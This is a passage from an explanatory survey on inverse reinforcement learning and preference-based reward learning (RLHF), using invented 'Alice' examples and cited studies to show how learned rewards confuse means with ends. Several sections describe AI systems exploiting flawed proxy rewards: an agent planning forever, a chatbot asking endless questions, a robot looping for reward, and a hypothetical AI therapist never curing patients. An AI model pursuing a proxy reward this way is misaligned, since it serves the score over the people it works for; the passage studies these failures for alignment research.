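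The method often picked unsolvable mazes, and blocking the goals in this way is a version of the counterfactual test. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for some squares and avoids others only because of where they lead. When walls cut off all three goals but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also trained their method on sets of ten environments and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. The table gives 100 times the worst loss after 100 demonstrations.

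| How the learner watched the expert | All ten environments very different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Taking each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Staying in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments all differed, nearly all the improvement came from their variety, and choosing among them added little. Choosing helped more when some environments mostly repeated information from others.

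These results depend on very favorable conditions. The expert had access to the layout of every maze and was noisily optimal, and the learner's model of the expert used the correct noise level.

### Learning from many people at once

An assistant may need to predict what Alice will do in a situation where it has seen other people but never her. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine data from many agents that share an environment but have different rewards. They assume that the agents' choices vary along only a few shared dimensions. Once the method has placed an agent on those dimensions, it can use the other agents' behaviour to predict what that agent would do in situations where it hasn't been observed.

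The test used 128 simulated agents and 500 observed decisions per agent. The table shows how well each agent's learned rewards correlated with its true rewards in states where the method had observed other agents but not that one.

| Simulated task | Pooling all agents | Learning from each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Finding the way through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
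| Choosing from recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The researchers tested the rewards under changed dynamics only in the third task, where users grow tired of topics they see too often. They made the service offer each user less and less of their favourite genre. Without this change, copying each user's past behaviour worked about as well as pooling. As the service changed, users spent more time in states that didn't appear in their recorded behaviour. For every extra tenth of their time there, two methods that didn't pool lost about 17 percentage points of return, while the pooled method showed no clear loss.

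The simulated agents differed along four hidden dimensions, so the assumption suited them. Real people may have reasons that nobody else shares, such as Alice's memories of her grandmother's garden, and pooling would tend to miss these. The pool also has to include people whose choices reveal the value being learned. Data from a million shoppers who all ignore prices would not help an assistant learn how much Alice cares about price. When Tran and colleagues removed data from the agents who revealed most about one dimension, errors grew mainly along that dimension, and removing the same amount of other data did much less harm.

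Pooling also can't help in situations that nobody has been in. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn preferences from people, points out that a robot can recover the intended preference in training and still behave unreliably around new objects or in a new layout.

### Assuming the answer

Tran and colleagues' agents share one environment, so their behaviour doesn't show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows. The researchers resolve this by assuming they already know the average reward in each state under some fixed way of choosing actions. Economists who estimate preferences from a series of choices often make a similar assumption, treating the reward of one "anchor" action as known in every state. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) warn that a wrong anchor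 can produce rewards that fit observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict behaviour when conditions change.

Suppose Alice eats vegetables only for her health, and her assistant uses resting as the anchor, assuming that it is worth 0 to her whether she is well or ill. In fact, resting in good health is worth 5 to her.

| | True reward | Reward learned with the wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Eating vegetables | −1 | 4 |
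| Resting in good health | 5 | 0 |
| Value of choosing vegetables | 4 | 4 |

Both columns predict the same dinners. The anchor ruled out health as an end, so the assistant had to treat vegetables as one, and it would keep serving them even if they no longer improved health.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also uses an anchor, in a simulation of sepsis treatment. A simulated expert chooses among eight combinations of treatments, with no treatment as the anchor. The researchers then change how patients respond, and a learner must choose treatments under the new dynamics. The usual approach learns the reward and then plans with it, so mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. Their minimax method solves both steps together, which cancels the main effect of one kind of mistake, a poor fit to the equations for the original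 environment.

With only 2,500 simulated cases from the expert, the new method cut the average squared error in the values of states (how well patients in them would do) from 83.4 to 6.7. But the error in the rewards fell by only about 16%, and the loss from choosing worse treatments than the best available barely fell, from 0.171 to 0.168. Lower error in estimated values is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned someone's ends well enough to act on them.

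Without an anchor or a second environment, a system has to act while several rewards still fit the observed behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three approaches. The system can pick any reward that fits, guard against the worst case, or average the rewards that fit.

Suppose vegetables are no longer linked to health, and the assistant can't tell whether they are now worth −1 or 4 to Alice. Ice cream is worth 2. If the assistant picks one of the two possible rewards arbitrarily, it could serve either meal. If it averages them, vegetables are worth 1.5, so it serves ice cream. It also serves ice cream if it minimises the worst-case loss, because wrongly serving vegetables would leave Alice 3 worse off, while wrongly serving ice cream would leave her 2 worse off. But if vegetables are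 worth 4 to her, ice cream is the wrong dinner, so asking her would be better than any of these three methods.

### People who make mistakes

People often infer what others want from what they do, so researchers have compared IRL's conclusions with people's. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes. People judged which of several marked places the figure was heading for, or predicted where it would go next. The researchers compared these answers with those of several models. In one model the figure had a single goal, in another it could change its goal on the way, and in a third it could have a subgoal, a place it had to pass through first.

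The model with changing goals matched people best in the first two experiments. The subgoal model did best in the third, which was designed to suggest subgoals. If the figure takes a detour through a place when a shorter path is open, the place can't be just a convenient stop on the way to the goal. But the detour doesn't show whether the figure wants to be there for its own sake or has an errand to run there.

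*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) added human failings to the model. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same chain was closer to where they started. A model that assumes good planning explains this choice poorly, because anyone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to the nearer branch. A model that allows for temptation can infer that the person planned to eat at the café and gave in. The paper also models false beliefs, such as those of someone who walks to a restaurant without knowing that it is closed. People who were shown the same behaviour also explained it by mistakes and temptation.

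Both studies suggest that the models capture some of the assumptions people share about how others choose, but neither shows that those assumptions are correct. The figure in the maze had no ends of its own and the diner was invented, so the researchers could measure only how well the models' inferences matched those of observers. If the observers share a misconception about temptation, a model that matches their judgments will reproduce it.

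Evans and colleagues had to decide which failings to include. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from data, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated demonstrators with known biases, such as short-sightedness, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. Learning the planner could lead to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was less accurate than an exact planner would have been, and this loss outweighed the gain. They concluded that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

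Researchers who already know the reward can more easily infer people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the researchers could use each player's serves to estimate what the player believed about where to aim. Alice's dinners have no agreed score that researchers could use in the same way.

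### Tests on real choices

Google Maps used IRL to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, the largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. The learned rewards reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and they improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. This is good evidence that IRL can learn useful trade-offs from real people, but the rewards don't show which features travellers want for their own sake. One cyclist may avoid hills because climbing is unpleasant and another because it drains an electric bike's battery. Both contribute to the same weight on hills, although a bigger battery would change only the second cyclist's route.

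*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred reward weights from ten trials of one person's arm movements and tested them on a second person. The weights predicted the path of the second person's arm well, but its speed less closely. This preliminary result suggests that the two people made similar trade-offs when reaching. However, both people did the same task, and that task is far from a test of everyday values.

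Economists have more experience predicting what people will do after a real change. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners' preferences, estimated while taxes on new cars were among the highest in the world. It predicts that lower taxes on cars and higher taxes on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution. Denmark had rarely changed its car tax much, so there was little past experience to check the prediction against.

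In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a model of parents' preferences against an experiment. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families to keep their children in school, and the government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first. Todd and Wolpin estimated their model without using any data from after the payments began, then used it to predict the programme's effects. Their predictions tracked what happened in the experiment.

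This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past behaviour, because the payments were not in the data used to train the model. But the payments changed only the immediate gain from sending a child to school, not what schooling led to later. Parents who valued education for its own sake and parents who valued it only for their children's future wages could have responded in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see how parents responded to learning that schooling no longer raised wages.

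## Learning from human comparisons and feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning learns only from what a person does. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't perform, such as a robot's backflip, so a system can also show someone two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly in this way. Comparisons also have an advantage over watching for separating ends from means, because the system can show Alice outcomes that never occur in her own kitchen, such as a plate of vegetables that does nothing for her health.

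### Choosing between two clips

Most later work follows the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A program controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or says they can't tell. A neural network learns a reward function that would explain the choices so far, while the program is trained to maximise that reward. People keep judging new clips as the program improves.

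To get from choices to rewards, the network needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a clip is the total reward collected within it, ignoring whatever follows. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the partial returns of two clips under the learned reward function, the probability that a person prefers the first is

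$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

If two clips have equal total reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's total is higher by 2, its chance rises to 88%. Training adjusts the reward function until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched programs trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it trained a simulated robot to do backflips.

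But the assumption behind this formula fails for Alice. Suppose one clip shows her eating vegetables and the other shows her eating ice cream, and both end when the plate is empty. If she eats vegetables only for her health, the partial returns are −1 and 2, so the formula predicts that she will prefer the ice cream clip 95% of the time. But she would usually prefer the vegetables, because she expects a later reward of 5 from better health. If she picks them 88% of the time, the network can fit her choices only by giving vegetables a reward 2 higher than ice cream. It then learns to treat vegetables as something she wants for their own sake, which is the conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues warn about.

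Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling raters to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the program had got into its situation. Raters did not fully comply. In a racing game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, although only passing it scored. This helped the program learn, because it got useful feedback before it had managed to pass a car. Rewarding a means often speeds up learning in this way, so a developer who looks only at performance on the training task may see no reason to stop raters from doing it.

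### Feedback on single steps

People also look beyond the immediate result when they reward or punish one action at a time. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested two accounts of such feedback with a virtual animal-training task. In the first, trainers expect the learner to maximise reward, so they choose rewards such that the right behaviour earns the most reward. In the second, trainers use a reward to tell the learner that its last action was correct. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and trained a learner over time in another, and both supported the second account. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) examine the same contrast in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and reach the conclusion in their title.

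An invented example shows how a learner can go wrong if it treats such feedback as reward. A trainer wants a dog to walk to a door and praises it for each step towards the door, but says nothing when it steps back. If praise is all the dog wants, its best plan is to step forward and back repeatedly for as long as the trainer keeps praising it, so it never reaches the door. Potential shaping avoids this problem by subtracting as much reward for the step back as it adds for the step forward, but a trainer who is only commenting on good steps has no reason to balance the feedback this way.

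### A test with a known reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have predictable results and the clip runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, its regret is

$$\text{regret} = V_*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V_*(s_T)\Big)$$

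A clip's regret is the best total reward available at its start, minus both the reward collected during the clip and the best total reward still available at its end, so a perfect clip has zero regret.

One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened so far. The second has the lower regret, and most people would surely choose it.

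The researchers needed to know people's reward function to compare the two models, so they taught participants one. Online workers learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares to make a profit. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers recruited 143 people, then excluded 58 for poor answers about the rules and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 people provided 1,812 choices.

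The table shows how well each model predicted choices the researchers had held back. The last column converts the prediction error into the probability the model typically gave to the choice people made.

| Model | Prediction error | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret with adjustable weights | 0.548 | 58% |

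Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model came close to predicting them all, partly because the researchers picked many pairs on which the two models disagreed.

The model in the last row estimates from the data how much weight people gave to each part of the formula. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward within the clip, the value of the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state −0.53. People therefore counted what they expected after the clip almost as heavily as what they saw in it. This is strong evidence against partial return, which gives the final state no weight. The evidence for regret is weaker, because regret gives the starting state a weight of −1 and people gave it only about half that.

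Both models produced near-optimal driving with enough human data, and the regret model needed less. But when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same underlying rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between the models. The same move can lead somewhere different on a new map, so this was the closest the experiment came to testing whether a model had found the drivers' ends. The researchers had just taught the drivers those ends, and nearly two thirds of the recruits hadn't passed the checks, so people judging clips about their own lives may choose differently.

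### Three models of one choice

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third model, in which people compare bootstrapped returns. A clip's bootstrapped return is its partial return plus the value that the person expects from the state where it ends. The paper compares bootstrapped return with partial return and with cumulative advantage, which is regret with its sign reversed. An action's advantage is $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, where $Q_*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

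| Model | Score of a clip | How the person's beliefs affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum r(s_t,a_t)$ | They don't |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum [Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)]$ | Through every step, and the learner assumes they are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$ | Through $V$, which the learner works out from the choices |

For the Alice who eats for her health, the three models give these scores:

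| Clip | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats vegetables | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Eats ice cream | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return both favour vegetables by 2, so her choice between these clips can't show which model describes her. The difference between the models matters when her beliefs are wrong.

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot on a grid. Two people both want the robot to reach the same treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. Clip A shows the robot moving left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows a longer move towards it. The person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, while the one who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

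In an invented example, the robot starts on the second square from the left in a row of seven squares. A treasure at the right-hand end is worth 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1.

| | Clip A: one step left | Clip B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return if the row has ends | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| Bootstrapped return if the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

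Under partial return, everyone should usually prefer A because it is shorter. Cumulative advantage allows for either preference, but the learner has to interpret the preference. Suppose the row has ends and the learner's model includes them, but the person thinks the row wraps around and chooses A. The learner treats the person's beliefs as correct, so it infers that there must be something good on the left. It will then send the robot there and leave it there. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can instead explain the choice by giving the left-hand square a high value without giving it any reward.

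Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that the learned reward function assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. They take this as a sign that people's choices reflect anticipated rewards. However, the finding comes from a run with 1,400 simulated comparisons, in which a program judged clips strictly by the reward they contained. The anticipated reward must therefore have come from how the network generalised. The raters in the racing game and the weights in the delivery experiment are better evidence about people.

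### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, a learner can recover a person's ends from choices between clips without knowing what the person believes. The first axiom is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles between them. Under this axiom, the person prefers whichever future collects more reward over time.

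Under the second axiom, the person imagines how events would continue after each clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following it. They must use the same rules to imagine every continuation, but the rules can be wrong. They must also believe that where a clip ends doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

According to the theorem, some pair of a reward function and a value function explains all the person's choices by bootstrapped return, and in any pair that does, the reward function also correctly ranks complete futures. The learner can then discard the value function, which contains the person's beliefs, and plan with the reward function and its own better knowledge of the world.

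The proof works because beliefs affect the learned reward function only through the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. The learned reward for each step is that step's reward minus this average. Different beliefs may change the average, but subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change how endless futures compare.

The requirement that clips have only passing effects is demanding, because people care a great deal about permanent effects. Alice may believe that one diet leads to lasting illness and another doesn't, but the axiom as stated excludes this belief. Marklund and Van Roy show that some preferences that violate the axiom, such as those of someone who ignores the future entirely, still fit the model if one adds an imaginary state to it.

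They also assume that the person's reward depends on states the learner can observe. Watching clips can also change people's beliefs. Someone who sees the robot bump into the left-hand edge may stop believing that the grid wraps around, and their later choices will then reflect a different value function from their earlier ones.

### Two people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid and stay there. The corner had a reward of 1 and every other square 0. One person believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through them and emerge on the opposite side. The second person valued all four corners highly because each seemed close to the goal. Both compared random clips of length three and chose between them by bootstrapped return, with some noise.

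The method recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the least rewarding square is 0 and the most rewarding is 1. The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square.

Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, one person would take between 12 and 21 hours to make 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot of work to learn the rewards of 25 squares. This learner estimated a separate reward and value for every square. A neural network could need fewer comparisons if similar squares had similar rewards.

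Learning slowed considerably when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. The logistic formula explains why. If two clips end in equally valuable states, an extra reward of 1 in one clip raises the chance that the person chooses it from 50% to 73%, a difference a learner will soon detect. If one clip's final state is worth 8 more than the other's, the same reward raises that clip's chance only from 99.97% to 99.99%. Someone who wants most things as means will often make choices of this second kind, so their terminal values will be the hardest to learn.

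### Clips that end in the same state

A learner can avoid this problem by showing people clips that end in the same state. Whatever the person expects to happen next, they expect it after both clips, so it cancels out:

$$\Big(\sum r_t + V(s_T)\Big) - \Big(\sum r'_t + V(s_T)\Big) = \sum r_t - \sum r'_t$$

When the clips end on the same square, the choice depends only on the rewards within them, even if the person's beliefs about the future are badly wrong. In the simulation, giving every clip the same final square sped up learning, and it helped most when the values were large.

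For Alice, both clips would have to end with her equally healthy. One shows her eating vegetables, and the other shows her eating ice cream and taking a tablet with the same benefits as the vegetables.

| | Alice eats for her health | Alice likes vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables, ending in good health | −1 + 5 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Ice cream and tablet, ending in good health | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
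| Chance of choosing the vegetables | 5% | 88% |

The two Alices, who chose identically at dinner, now choose differently. This is the substitute test for an end, carried out with clips.

The cancellation works only if the clips match in every later outcome Alice cares about. If she notices that the tablets cost more than the vegetables, she will expect to have less money after that clip, and her choice will again include some instrumental value. She must also believe what the clip shows. If she doesn't believe the tablet works, she will judge the clip as if it ended in worse health, much as the students in Royzman and colleagues' study kept expecting harm after the interviewer had ruled it out.

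A shared ending helps, but a shared beginning can hide information the learner needs. Potential shaping changes a clip's bootstrapped return only by the potential of the state where the clip begins. If both clips always begin in the same state, and each action always has the same result, the change cancels out and the learner can't detect it. In the example where Alice plans dinner, eats vegetables and becomes healthy, suppose one clip shows all of this and another begins just after she has eaten. Both end with her healthy, so they differ only in whether she eats the vegetables. If she has no preference between the clips, eating the vegetables is worth nothing to her in itself.

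### When the learner assumes the wrong model

Bootstrapped return is the safer assumption when nobody knows whether people choose by bootstrapped return or partial return. If a person ignores the future, the learner can set every value to zero and still recover the right rewards. Assuming partial return when people choose by bootstrapped return does more harm, because the learned reward then depends on which clips people happened to see. The learner gives an action extra reward whenever its clips end in promising states, even if the person's expectations are correct.

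None of the three models is safe if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learned reward then reflects what would be best if those beliefs were true. This is a serious concern because Ho and colleagues' trainers also seem to have judged whether each step was good. In the delivery experiment, the half-sized weight on the starting state is about midway between the weight under bootstrapped return, which is zero, and the weight under regret.

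Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model with an extra term for the starting state. That would fit the delivery data better, but it could bring back the ambiguity. If the learner can set this term freely and each action always has the same result, it can move reward from health to vegetables and adjust the starting and final terms so that the predicted choices stay the same. Restricting the rewards, such as by making them depend only on the state, could prevent this.

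Cumulative advantage leaves the same ambiguity even when the person's beliefs are correct, because potential shaping doesn't change any action's advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret would reveal the best behaviour, whereas choices based on partial return can fail to. But this guarantee covers only the environment in which people made the choices, so it doesn't show whether Alice would still want vegetables if they stopped improving her health.

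### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people don't choose by partial return, it is surprising that the standard method works so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. If people choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it learns the advantage of each action and then uses that advantage as a reward.

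If the advantages are learned perfectly, this mistake does no harm in the original environment. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so a program that always takes the best action gets the highest possible total, zero, and gains nothing by looking ahead. The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. They put all the information needed to choose an action into the immediate reward, and in the researchers' tests programs learned faster from them than from the true reward.

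Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether the same number has been added to the score of every action, because this doesn't change which clip has the higher total. Imperfect learning may therefore give the best action in each state a score of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. If the score is 0.1, a robot can earn 0.4 by walking round four squares and back to where it began, and it can repeat this for ever instead of finishing its task. If the score is −0.1, every step lowers the robot's total, so it will try to end the task quickly even when it should carry on.

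Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, comparing programs that used the learned advantages as rewards with programs that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the most profitable loop correctly predicted which program would do better. In the other two, both programs did nearly perfectly.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and the reward is fixed at zero. This gives the learner a reference point for its scores. In the delivery experiment, removing these clips from the human data made the partial-return learner drive far worse than a van moving at random, while the regret learner remained close to perfect. But including them only brings the best scores closer to zero, not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn against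 relying on this remedy.

The argument that the mistake is harmless also depends on the dynamics staying the same. For the Alice who eats for her health, vegetables have an advantage of 0 and ice cream has an advantage of −2. If vegetables no longer improve her health, the correct advantages become −3 for vegetables and 0 for ice cream. A system that stored the old advantages as rewards would keep serving vegetables.

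### Changing how people choose

Developers could also try to make people's choices fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways. The first shows people the quantities they are supposed to compare. This requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. The second trains people to follow a particular model, and the third changes the wording of the question. Rewording the question increased conformity, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. This is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' experience that telling raters to judge only the clip didn't stop them from rewarding progress.

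Another approach is to model what people believe about the behaviour they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who see only part of what an AI system did and fill in the rest. Given an exact model of how they do this, a learning algorithm can infer what they want, apart from an ambiguity that disappears under certain conditions. Marklund and Van Roy's method doesn't require knowing the person's beliefs, but it assumes that the person sees everything in the clip.

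Researchers could test these ideas on real data that already exists. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) took 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot and turned them into comparisons. The corrected movement counts as better than the one it replaced, and in one version of the method, each moment before the person stepped in also counts as better than the next. The first kind of comparison was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the second for predicting when they would intervene. But people may stop a robot because of where it is heading as well as what it is doing. The method learns a single score for both, so its success doesn't show that it separated reward from value.

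### Comparing a chatbot's answers

When developers train a chatbot, raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and each answer counts as a single action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that this effectively removes the differences between models of how people choose. The chatbot only has to give the answer with the higher score, whether that score is a reward, an advantage or a bootstrapped return.

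Knox and colleagues argue that advantage is the most consistent interpretation. Developers usually train the chatbot as if nothing followed its answer, although conversations often continue. Ignoring what follows would be strange with a reward but is right with an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later consequences.

The distinction matters again if developers want the chatbot to plan over a whole conversation. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that asks a clarifying question because the question will lead to better advice. If the system treats the rater's approval as a reward, it could earn more reward by asking question after question and never giving the advice.

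These comparisons are also poorly suited to separating reward from value. Both answers start from the same prompt, and if the state includes the whole conversation so far, they always lead to different states. The system can then learn only the sum of an answer's reward and the value of the state it leads to, just as watching Alice's dinners revealed only the sum of taste and health. To separate reward from value, raters could compare longer conversations that reach the same result by different routes, such as two that end with the same correct advice, one after three questions and the other after none.

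Marklund and Van Roy tested their method only on simulated people in a 25-square grid. Knox and colleagues' human data came from a delivery game with 100 squares, and neither test involved language.

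## What goes wrong when means and ends are confused

An assistant will sometimes mistake a means for an end, or an end for a means, whichever method it uses to learn what Alice wants. Researchers have documented many cases of means treated as ends but far fewer of the opposite mistake, perhaps because the losses it causes are harder to see.

### The three-state model

Suppose Alice loves holidays but can take one only occasionally, and she hates the planning each one requires. This invented example illustrates a model that Marklund and colleagues studied, in which an agent is always in one of three states and tries to get the highest average reward per step.

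| State | In Alice's life | True reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Ordinary working weeks | 0 | If the agent tries to leave, it reaches the instrumental state with probability $\epsilon$ at each step |
| Instrumental | Planning a holiday | −1 | The agent stays, or moves to the terminal state |
| Terminal | The holiday | $M$ | The agent returns to the common state |

Let $M$ be 20 and $\epsilon$ be 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one step planning and one on holiday. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that plans forever gets the worst possible average, −1 per step.

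Now suppose the agent has a proxy, meaning a reward function that its developers use in place of the true one. The proxy is correct except that it pays $x$ for planning. Planning for ever then earns $x$ per step, and taking holidays earns $(20 + x)/17$. Planning for ever is better whenever $x$ is more than 1.25. In general, if $\hat r$ is the proxy and the states are numbered 1 to 3 in the order of the table, the agent stays in the instrumental state when $\hat r(2)$ is greater than $\hat r(1)$ and

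$$\hat r(2) > \frac{\hat r(1) + \epsilon\, \hat r(3)}{1 + \epsilon}$$

A payment of 1.25 for planning is small beside the 20 for a holiday, but the agent can collect it at every step.

Conflation easily produces a payment of this size. Planning has a reward of −1 but a high value, because a holiday comes next. Measured from the common state, the value of planning is about 16.8 and the value of being on holiday about 18.9. If a learned reward function is a mixture of reward and value, with a share $\beta$ of value, then

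$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

| Share of value in the mixture | Proxy reward for planning | Proxy reward for the holiday | Proxy average from planning for ever | Proxy average from taking holidays | True average of what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 20 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 19.89 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 13% | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.31 | 1.24 | −1 |
| 100% | 16.76 | 18.88 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1 |

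The agent behaves perfectly until the conflation share reaches about 12.6%, then behaves as badly as it can. A developer who tested a system with 10% conflation would find nothing wrong and would not know how close it was to failing. The proxy also ranks the holiday above planning in all four rows, so checking whether it orders the three states sensibly would not reveal the problem either.

The share needed depends on how rare and how valuable the end is. The same calculation gives these results for other settings:

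| Reward in the terminal state | Average wait in the common state | Share of value that makes the agent stay with the means |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 step | No share is enough |
| 20 | 2 steps | 63% |
| 20 | 15 steps | 13% |
| 20 | 100 steps | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.2% |

### Three theorems and their limits

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises the pattern in the last table. Even the slightest conflation will make an agent that maximises the proxy earn −1 per step if the terminal reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof's conditions are stricter than necessary. For 13% conflation, they require a reward above about 530 and an average wait of more than 23 steps, but a reward of 20 and an average wait of 15 steps already cause the failure.

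Their second theorem concerns learning from comparisons, where people's choices reflect the future they expect as well as what they see. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes they choose by partial return, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same state. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips produce a mixture.

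The third theorem shows that, in the three-state model, such a learner stays in the instrumental state for ever whenever $M$ is greater than $(1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2)/(1 - \epsilon^2)$, which is about 1.08 when $\epsilon$ is 1/15. Because planning subtracts 1 from the total value, a holiday worth less than 1 isn't worth taking, so the theorem covers nearly every case in which Alice would want to go.

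Marklund and colleagues suggest that an environment is vulnerable if the agent can't often visit some states with a high reward, and can easily revisit other states that have a high value but a reward well below average. Alice's holidays fit this description, but her dinners don't, because she can enjoy good health every day. In the earlier example, vegetables were worth −1 and ice cream 2, so an assistant that treated vegetables as an end after the link to health had failed would leave her 3 worse off at each dinner, which is a steady but limited loss.

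They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. A system that learned its rewards from professional transcripts might treat these short periods of resistance as rewarding in themselves. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the system would earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step.

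The theorems support these examples only by analogy. Marklund and colleagues proved their result on slight conflation only for the three-state model, and they acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real settings. A reward function learned from people is unlikely to mix reward and value in fixed proportions. It may reward some means too much and ignore others, and whether that causes a failure depends on which means the agent can repeat.

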